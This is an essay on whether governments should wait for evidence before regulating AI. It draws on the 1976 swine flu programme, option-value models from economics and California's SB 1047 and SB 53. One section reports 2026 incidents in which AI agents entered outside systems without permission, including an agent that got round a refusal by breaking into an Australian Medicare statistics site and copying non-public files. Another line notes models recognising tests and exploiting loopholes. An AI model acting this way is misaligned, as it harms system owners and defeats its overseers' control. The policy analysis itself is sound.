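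The swine flu case is the most useful one for AI policy. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the programme caused some deaths.

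The decision was defensible on the information available. The programme had a budget of $135 million, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the programme would have been worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. This rough calculation leaves out the lives a pandemic would have taken and the harm the vaccine did.

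As a compromise, a government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues dismissed this idea during a coffee break, because distributing the vaccine would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began. The stockpile would have been the best choice if officials could have distributed it faster than the flu spread. Similarly, waiting for evidence about AI works only if governments can respond faster than the harm spreads, and a law that takes five years is too slow.

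### Harm that nobody can undo

Speed matters most when harm is permanent, as it can be when a developer releases a model's weights. A later law could forbid people to keep the copies they have downloaded, but the police would have to find those copies. Evidence that a model is dangerous is therefore far more useful before its weights are released.

How much society loses depends on how soon someone else could have built the same model. If training costs fall as fast as Clark thinks, releasing a model's weights may only bring the danger forward by a few years. Losing those years matters less if governments would not have used them to prepare.

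Restrictions can also cause permanent losses. If open weights would have helped researchers find a treatment a year sooner, restricting them means that patients the treatment would have saved die in that year. But a developer who withholds weights for a year can still publish them afterwards.

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Clark thinks that grants of power to governments are just as permanent, but Colorado's retreat from its own AI law shows that a legislature can undo a rule. Option value therefore favours delaying a release of weights long enough to test the model properly. It gives much less support to a general halt in AI development, which would also stop work that developers could still reverse.

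### Laboratories' agents in other people's systems

Until 2026, people who feared losing control of AI had to rely mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. That year, several companies' agents entered outside computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, mentions a similar case in May involving Google's Gemini and three companies, but gives no source.

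The best-documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicine. When the agent could not get certain data, it broke into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics and copied files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament. In Australian time, the main dates were:

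- 19 June: the agent enters the website.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems.
- 11 September: government staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirm that the website has a security flaw.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office learns of the breach.
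- 24 September: the government tells the public.

The government heard nothing about the Medicare breach for 83 days. For the first 54, OpenAI had apparently not noticed what its agent had done. It discovered the breach when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the breach might have stayed unknown for much longer, because the government's own systems had not detected it either.

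OpenAI then took another 29 days to send the email. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

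The agent did little damage, but the delay could still have mattered because the website still had the flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, attackers had ample time to exploit this one during the month the government was unaware.

A duty to report incidents could have shortened only the last 29 days of this delay, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. To shorten the first 54 days, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents. Such monitoring seems feasible. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models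 in real time during tests. He said this had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours.

The case supports what Casper and colleagues say about disclosure, though not completely. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The public still knows only about incidents that someone found and chose to reveal. Yet OpenAI did report this one, and both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

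On 10 November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced a new AI safety regulator. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to tell the government immediately when a model goes rogue. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only asks officials to consider such a duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Even with a clear case and a willing government, then, binding rules will probably come at least six months after the breach, and perhaps much later.

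The government has not been fully open either. It published the review's recommendations without the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes After* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the evidence supports the recommendations.

### What the incidents prove

The incidents show that the early warnings were partly right. AI safety researchers had long argued that a system with a harmless goal might do harmful things to achieve it. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, and when it met a refusal, it found a way round it. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. It is now hard to dismiss unintended behaviour by capable agents as science fiction.

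These incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles calls the impact "relatively minor", and the files contained overall statistics rather than patients' records. None of the published accounts suggests that the agent tried to avoid being shut down or to get anything beyond the data for its task. How much someone should now raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how likely they had thought such incidents were, as in Hickman's example of the power cut.

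People who prefer to wait for evidence can also cite the incidents, because accidents that did limited damage provided usable evidence before any catastrophe. OpenAI paused some of its training and improved its monitoring, and the Australian government began preparing a law on a specific problem it could now describe. Such evidence is a better basis for legislation than OpenAI's list of imagined misuses of GPT-2.

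But the Medicare breach was discovered late and partly by luck, and other dangers may give less warning. Agents that enter other people's systems by mistake will probably cause many small accidents before a very large one, whereas a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no small accidents first. There is some evidence for this worry in existing models. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. An engineered pandemic might also arrive without a milder one before it. MIRI claims that the first failure of a system smarter than humans would be the last, and mild failures by weaker systems do not refute that.

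Waiting is therefore more reasonable for a danger such as unauthorised access by agents, where a government can expect more evidence soon and improve its rules as it arrives. When a danger could stay hidden or strike all at once, the absence of accidents is not very reassuring, and a government has to rely more on tests and on a convincing threat model.

The incidents could also start to provide the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor said were missing for estimating AI risks. Researchers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but to do the same for AI incidents they would need to know how many serious incidents happened, in how many runs, and how the rate changes as models improve. OpenAI searched billions of runs, and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records without finding similar cases on Australian sites.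 Researchers can combine such figures into a rate only if the companies count the same things, and according to Infobae, the Australian government has not yet said what counts as a model out of control.

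## When waiting pays: a worked model

Waiting for evidence makes sense if the evidence is likely to arrive before serious harm does. How likely it has to be depends on how bad the harm would be, what a rule costs, and whether legislators would repeal a rule that proved unnecessary. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, first about the environment and more recently about AI.

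### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about the environmental costs of an activity can be a reason to restrict it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument using a tract of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, but by the start of the second period the planner will know whether developing the land is a good idea.

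Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the second period developed land will be worth either $60 million more than preserved land or $40 million less, with equal chances. On average development is $10 million better, so a planner who looked only at the average would build now. A planner who keeps the land for one period can build only if the news is good, which is worth $30 million on average (half of $60 million). Waiting therefore has an option value of $20 million:

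Option value = expected value of choosing after learning − expected value of the best choice before learning

Building now is worthwhile only if it earns at least $20 million extra in the first period. As Fisher points out, the option to wait has value only because the planner learns something in the meantime. It would also have no value if the planner could simply restore the land after a mistake.

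### Irreversibility on both sides

In the land example only development is irreversible, so option value favours preservation. But regulation can also have irreversible costs. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a policy that makes companies spend money on cleaner equipment. There is a reason to wait, because they cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be less harmful than feared, but also a reason to act now, because pollution stays in the environment for years.

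In Pindyck's numerical example, the policy costs $2 billion and prevents damage with an expected value of $2.5 billion. Under a conventional analysis, the government would adopt it immediately. But in ten years the government will know whether the pollution does half as much damage as currently expected or one and a half times as much. Waiting to find out is better by $87 million. If the pollution disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million.

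Both kinds of irreversibility matter for AI. Nobody could undo an engineered pandemic or recall a model's weights once they were released, and Clark's ratchet would make a needless law just as permanent. The economist Charles Sims writes that in environmental policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage. That may not be true for AI, because the worst harms people fear from it are much larger than most environmental damage.

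### A model with two periods

Suppose a government has to decide whether to adopt a rule against a danger that may not be real. There are two periods, each a few years long, and five things matter:

- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- c is what the rule costs society in each period.
- H1 and H2 are the harms in the first and second periods if the danger is real and there is no rule.
- q is the chance that clear evidence of a real danger arrives before the second period.
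- r is the chance that legislators repeal the rule after the first period if it is needless.

The rule prevents all of the harm. A government that acts now pays for the rule in the first period. It pays again in the second period if the danger is real, or if the danger is not real but legislators fail to repeal the rule:

Expected cost of acting now = c + pc + (1 − p)(1 − r)c

A government that waits pays nothing for the rule at first, but society suffers H1 if the danger is real. In the second period the government adopts the rule if evidence has arrived. Otherwise it does nothing, and society suffers H2 if the danger is real:

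Expected cost of waiting = pH1 + p[qc + (1 − q)H2]

Suppose p = 0.1, c = 10, H1 = 20, H2 = 500 and r = 0.2. The units could be billions of dollars. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates about AI.

- Acting now costs 10 + 1 + 7.2 = 18.2.
- Waiting costs 2 + 0.1 × (9 + 50) = 7.9 if q = 0.9.
- Waiting costs 2 + 0.1 × (5 + 250) = 27.5 if q = 0.5.

The two choices cost the same when q is about 0.69. Two governments could therefore agree about how likely and how bad the danger is, and still be right to choose differently because one expects evidence sooner. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar result in climate economics, where waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action.

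### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so opponents of a needless rule don't need a majority to repeal it. If the clause made repeal certain (r = 1), the loss from acting now would be only 11. The break-even value of q would rise to about 0.84, so evidence would have to be more dependable for waiting to be the better choice.

But a sunset clause can also end a rule that society needs. The formula for acting now assumes that the government always keeps the rule if the danger is real. Losing a needed rule saves a cost of 10 but causes a harm of 500. With a 10% chance that the danger is real, each percentage point of risk that a needed rule lapses adds 0.49 to the expected cost. Ensuring that needless rules are repealed saves 7.2, so the clause does more harm than good if the chance of losing a needed rule is above about 15%.

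Legislators who renewed the rule only after clear evidence of danger would easily exceed that limit. If q = 0.5, they would let a needed rule lapse half the time. A sunset clause therefore helps only if legislators are willing to renew a rule without such evidence.

### Paying for evidence

A government can also try to make evidence arrive sooner. Suppose a reporting law costs 1 and raises q from 0.5 to 0.9. Waiting then costs 7.9 + 1 = 8.9 in total, less than acting now or waiting without the law. It is even less than 11, the cost of acting now if repeal were certain.

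If the law raises q only to 0.6, the total is 23.6, which is better than waiting without the law but worse than acting now. The law has to raise q to about 0.71 to beat acting now. Supporters of a reporting law therefore need to show that it would reveal the danger in time, not just that it costs little. A law that produced paperwork but hardly any warnings could do harm if it led the government to put off a rule it should have adopted.

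### A government that insists on proof

In the formula for waiting, the government adopts the rule only if evidence arrives, which is sometimes a mistake. If q = 0.5, a real danger has a 50% chance of producing no clear evidence by the second period, so the absence of evidence lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 5%. The expected harm is then about 26, while the rule costs 10, so the government should adopt the rule even without clear evidence.

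A government that waits one period and then adopts the rule with or without evidence faces an expected cost of 12, made up of 2 in expected harm in the first period and 10 for the rule in the second. Acting now has an expected cost of 18.2. With these numbers, the case for acting immediately depends on the fear that a government that waits will later refuse to act without proof.

Many people in AI safety have that fear, and the calls for a high standard of evidence give them some reason for it. One remedy is to pass a law now that takes effect later, so the government does not need to win the argument again. This works only if the early harm, H1, is small. If H1 were above 82, acting now would be better than a delayed start.

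### What each side disputes

MIRI's staff would put p close to 1 and q close to 0, since they think the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. With those values, the model strongly favours acting now. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can justify a value for p, and the model's result depends on p. If q = 0.5, acting now is better when p is above about 7%, and this threshold rises to about 23% if q = 0.9.

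Casper and colleagues mostly dispute the value of q, which they think is low because developers hold so much of the evidence. They also think process rules could raise it. People who want strong evidence before any committal rule have to assume that q is already fairly high or that the harm from being late is modest.

If Clark is right that nobody can take power back from governments, r is 0. Acting now would then cost 20, and waiting would be better if q were above about 0.65, down from 0.69. But a model with only two periods understates the cost of a permanent law. If a needless rule lasted for ten more periods instead of one, its expected cost after the first period would rise from 9 to 90. Waiting would then be better even if evidence never arrived, assuming H2 stayed at 500. Colorado's retreat from its AI law suggests that r is not 0, but one case is weak evidence of how long an established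 licensing agency would last.

The two sides often have different rules in mind, and therefore different values of c. If q = 0.5, acting now is better only if the rule costs less than about 15 per period. A worldwide halt would cost far more than a testing requirement, so someone could reasonably support immediate testing and still oppose the halt.

They also disagree about how bad the worst outcome is. If H2 were 5,000 instead of 500, waiting would be better only if q were above 0.97, so almost any doubt about whether the warning would come in time would justify acting now.

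### Rules that only partly work

The rule in the model prevents all the harm, which no real law would do. If it prevented only half, acting now would cost 44.2 and waiting would cost 40 with q = 0.5, so waiting would be the better choice even though the danger is just as great. With these numbers, a rule has to prevent about two-thirds of the harm to be worth adopting now.

A single country might struggle to reach that level, because developers elsewhere could build the same systems. A rule that pulled safety researchers away from the most serious problems, as in 1a3orn's first story, would do even worse and might increase the danger. Delayed benefits count toward c. If a rule delays a useful medicine, c includes the deaths of patients during the delay and may be much larger than the developers' expenses.

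Adding up expected costs also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a moderate loss that is sure to happen. Many people would give up more to avoid the enormous loss. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, AI speeds up growth but may cause human extinction, and the best choice depends crucially on how averse people are to risk.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

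Economists outside the AI safety community have built more detailed models. The planner in these models usually decides how fast society should adopt the technology, so delaying adoption is a precaution rather than a decision to go without one.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may also cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will happen.

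In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the chance that the technology is disastrous at 20%, and the average time before a disaster (if one is coming) at 20 years. A disaster does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector that uses the technology, and half of those sectors cannot switch back. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% chance to about 8%. The planner therefore adopts the technology slowly at first, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and takes about 40 years to adopt it everywhere.

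If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement delays adoption because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that an irreversible disaster would lose far more than a short delay would. The result depends on the damage being large. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

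Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. Banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date would be simpler, and still better than no regulation. Both policies require the government to know roughly where the damage would be greatest.

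Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the right values for their parameters are hugely uncertain. Their results also concern the use of AI across the economy, so they are less informative about a danger that could arise inside a laboratory before anyone outside it uses the system.

They also assume that people learn about the danger over time, no matter how little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) studies the opposite case, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In his model, the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted.

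If people can stop using AI when they discover harm, they have a reason to adopt it faster. Suppose there are two periods. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each, a harmful system also does damage of 5 in each, and results in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If full use in the first period would reveal any harm, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 32%, because society can stop after one bad period and otherwise continue to benefit.

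When adoption is irreversible, the best policy depends on what the planner already believes. An optimist who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere should slow down, while a pessimist may want to allow a little use to learn from it.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is persuasive for harms that people can detect while the damage is still tolerable. It is a poor guide to testing for an existential risk, because a bad result could be the catastrophe itself. But it shows a problem with the two-period model above. If a rule stops people from using a system, they may never find out that the rule was unnecessary, which makes repeal less likely.

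### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator, but may care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control, and forbids the company to go faster. It adjusts the limit as it learns more.

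Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however its interests differ from society's within the range the model allows. The company can still go more slowly than the limit. If it does so because it expects bad news, its caution also protects everyone else.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to replace later. This partly answers the worry that early rules become outdated, since the limit changes with the evidence. But the regulator needs an initial estimate of the danger to set the limit, so people who disagree about p would still disagree about the speed. They also assume that the regulator can enforce the limit, which a government might struggle to do with developers abroad.

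### What the extra time is used for

A delay can also give researchers time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay development by no more than a year. The limit on delay represents the threat that a rival country would catch up if the delay were longer.

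The answer depends on how much safety research reduces the danger. Nobody has measured this, so Gan bases the numbers on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the final system without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take roughly 17 months at about three months per halving, even if a developer used all its computing power for safety. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the extra year allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, therefore, no policy can keep both promises.

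With development at full speed, the scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe. In one plan Gan examines, the developer works only on safety at first, then follows its original development schedule while using its spare computing power for more safety research. This lowers the chance to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

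The 75% and 8% figures are no more reliable than the judgements behind them. The rival country is also only a fixed deadline in Gan's model, so it cannot respond to the leading country by speeding up, slowing down or agreeing to a joint limit.

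## Laws that ask for evidence first: California from SB 1047 to SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated the most expensive AI models before any of them had caused a catastrophe. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. In between, people argued about whether a lack of evidence justified delaying a law or passing one.

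### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as models made by heavily retraining one of these at a cost of more than $10 million. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion resembles 1a3orn's first principle about the biology studies.

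Before training a model, a developer had to set up protection against theft, be able to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. It had to publish the protocol, with sensitive parts removed, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model or using it internally, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026 an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

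Most of these are process rules, but the bill also had a substantive one. It forbade developers to release or use a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and nobody could say exactly how much risk was unreasonable.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation, even before it caused harm. The main fines applied only if a violation had hurt someone, damaged or taken property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it could reach 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

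### Anthropic's two letters

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The committee's analysis opens with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who listed human extinction among the possible dangers. But some people who feared a catastrophe did not support the bill.

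In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic declined to support the version of SB 1047 then before the Assembly. The bill would have required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, let the state sue for large penalties even when no harm had occurred, and created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance. Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew which precautions work. Its own leaders had spent months drafting its responsible scaling policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It warned that an agency that had never built a frontier model might choose the wrong precautions and lock the industry into them.

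Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. A developer would have to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but could decide what to put in it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest sceptics, because a company that did not believe in the danger could skip the precautions and accept the risk of liability.

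Others would share the company's risk, however. Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, so a firm worth $1 billion has no more to lose from a $200 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one. If a disaster caused human extinction, no one could be held liable. Anthropic left room for the state to act before an imminent catastrophe happened, but the state would have to know about the danger in time.

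The Assembly then amended the bill to drop the proposed agency, narrow enforcement before harm occurred, and make the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to the developer's liability. On 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It still worried that the audits could bring back the detailed standards the Assembly had just removed, because auditors would have to follow another state agency's regulations when judging whether a developer had taken "reasonable care".

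In the same letter, Anthropic suggested that experts disagreed about the bill because rapid progress makes regulation urgent but also keeps changing which precautions are best. Anthropic thought serious misuse could begin in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might start to make sense in as little as two to three. By these estimates, the danger could arrive before anyone knew how to write detailed rules against it. Anthropic therefore favored a law that requires a safety process without prescribing what the process contains.

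Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition. For example, the July version had included rules on the pricing of computing power, which have little to do with catastrophes. Anthropic warned that it would be terrible for the field if people came to associate protection against catastrophe with burdensome or illogical rules. This warning is a milder form of Clark's worry about a backlash.

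Others were more willing to accept a binding law. Transformer argued that companies under competitive pressure will break their safety promises unless the law enforces them, and that if legislators waited until a model showed a dangerous capability, a law might take another 24 months. But Transformer also said it was too early to write particular tests and safeguards into law, and it interpreted SB 1047 as leaving those to the companies.

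Some of the strongest opposition came from outside the AI safety community. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the bill's underlying design still had substantial problems.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He said that any solution should be informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis"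 of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom's objection about small models is a reason to cover more models, which conflicts with his objection about basic tasks. He could answer that both problems come from regulating by size instead of risk. He was right that the bill would miss dangerous models that cost little. It allowed a state agency to revise the computation threshold every year from 2027, but the statute set the $100 million minimum and adjusted it only for inflation, so the agency could not have extended the bill to cover a dangerous model that cost less.

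His point about basic tasks is less convincing for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. A system that screens job applicants is risky because of how an employer uses it. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is risky even if almost all its users want help with their emails, because the developer cannot tell in advance which users will misuse it.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's statement that companies must adopt safety protocols. He thought the bill would mainly have made anyone who spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow such a protocol. This summary leaves out the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but it describes most of the bill fairly.

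Newsom did not define "trajectory analysis", but the phrase seems to mean an estimate of what models will be able to do and when. If so, the record of such forecasts since 2022 gives little reason to think it would have stayed accurate for long. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work on the analysis with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers and industry leaders. Li had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

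### What the call for evidence recommended

Li was also one of the seventeen researchers who asked in 2024 that highly committal policy meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues report that the seventeen proposed four milestones: a classification of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to the conditions that would justify them. Casper and colleagues think anyone could agree with these milestones, but find them too vague to tell when they have been met. For example, researchers had already published a large database of AI risks, which might meet the first one.

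The blueprint is the most useful of the four. Transformer noted that it closely resembles if-then commitments, because it imposes no restriction until the evidence arrives but specifies in advance what evidence would trigger one. Transformer suspects that people who demand evidence but refuse to name any such trigger may simply oppose regulation. Asking them to name one is a fair test, and supporters of early restrictions should likewise say which results would persuade them to lift a rule.

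An expanded version of the call, published in July 2025 with more signatories, is much more specific. It accepts that companies have used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and it recommends policies that produce evidence. Under these policies, governments would encourage testing before release, including by outsiders, require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and track the harm that models cause after release.

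It also recommends legal protection for independent researchers. Researchers often have to defeat a model's safeguards to find out how easily someone could misuse it. This breaks most developers' terms of service, so even researchers acting in good faith risk a ban or a lawsuit.

The signatories also responded to the complaint that the original call had hidden five authors' ties to companies. In October 2024 they added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The 2025 version lists companies for three of the five, and for several people whom Casper and colleagues had not mentioned. This deals with most of the complaint, and also shows that such ties were more common among the signatories than the original count suggested, although some may be recent.

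### Fifteen ways to get evidence

By 2025 the two groups agreed that policy should generate evidence. Casper and colleagues go further in treating a lack of evidence as a positive reason to pass process rules. Their fifteen goals can be grouped as follows:

- Institutions: a government institute that studies AI risks and tests systems
- Basic facts: registration of frontier models, a description of each model and its intended uses, and an account of the computing power used
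- Risk management: internal risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures and shutdown procedures
- Scrutiny: access to all these documents, comparison of documents in court, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports
- Labelling: marks that identify AI-generated content

Some of these duties are light. Under the goal on shutdown, a developer would only have to document whether it has a procedure for shutting down its systems and what that procedure is. It could comply by admitting that it has none, whereas SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models. The lighter rule would not stop a runaway model, but the government would learn which companies had no way to do so, and legislators could then decide whether to demand more.

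Independent assessment would cost developers more. An outside organisation would examine the model and report its own methods, findings and level of access. An assessor who can only question a finished model may miss problems that someone with the developer's internal records would find. Unless readers know how much access the assessor had, they can't tell whether a report that finds no problems means that the model is safe or that the assessor saw very little.

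Comparison in court is the most ambitious of the fifteen. If a developer were sued, the court could compare its safety documents with those of similar companies. A developer that had tested much less than its competitors would look careless, so each company would have a reason to match the most thorough. This would also weaken the incentive to leave dangers unrecorded, since sparse records would look bad too. However, the comparison only works if at least one company tests and documents its models properly. SB 1047 contained a version of this rule, which directed courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those for comparably powerful models.

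### Are process rules cheap?

Casper and colleagues say that the downside of a registration rule is practically negligible. They don't go that far for the full set of fifteen goals, but still expect the burdens to be far lighter than those of substantive rules. They note that large developers have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments.

Anthropic's letters give some support to this. The company judged that its own policy, which resembles the protocols in SB 1047, was a reasonable burden for anyone able to spend $100 million on a model. Companies have an interest in exaggerating such burdens, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. But a large company may not mind a rule that would be harder on a smaller rival. Neither Anthropic nor Casper and colleagues gave a figure for the cost.

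The details of a process rule can make it much more burdensome. Anthropic complained that a 72-hour deadline for incident reports would distract the people trying to deal with the incident, and asked for 15 days. It also said that developers could not describe every later test in reproducible detail before starting a training run that lasts for months. Both requirements would take up the limited attention of safety staff, as in 1a3orn's story about Alice.

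Process rules might also lead to overreach. Casper and colleagues accept that the information these rules produce could lead to stricter laws, but say this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators. Their reply does not address Anthropic's worry about auditors. If auditors or officials start to treat particular tests as compulsory, a process rule becomes a substantive one without new evidence or a vote.

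The opposite danger is that the documents are uninformative. Anthropic pointed out that if a law required only transparency, a company could announce very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Casper and colleagues want outside access and comparison in court to keep the documents from becoming a formality. Their claim about negligible costs is therefore convincing only for registration. The benefit of more elaborate requirements depends on whether somebody competent reads the documents and can act on them. If nobody does, the paperwork may even do harm, as in the two-period model.

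### From the California report to SB 53

The experts Newsom had turned to published their report in June 2025. Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They wrote the report with Bommasani and colleagues, and the group took no position on any bill. Their eight principles are about how to make policy and include no estimate of when models will become dangerous.

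The California Report on Frontier AI Policy counts simulations and historical cases as evidence. It argues that medicine can insist on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that. It also warns that early decisions are hard to reverse, as they were with the internet, and recommends that governments assess risks while a technology is still taking shape. For developers it proposes a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies publish information and outsiders can check it.

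Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on these recommendations. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added requirements that developers disclose which capabilities they treat as dangerous and whether they can shut their models down. The final bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), kept only the first requirement. When Newsom signed it, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

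The two bills compare as follows:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and some retrained versions | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later training |
| Who has the fullest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must set out protections that amount to reasonable care | Must describe the company's approach to ten topics |
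| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the company publishes a transparency report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Company discloses how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
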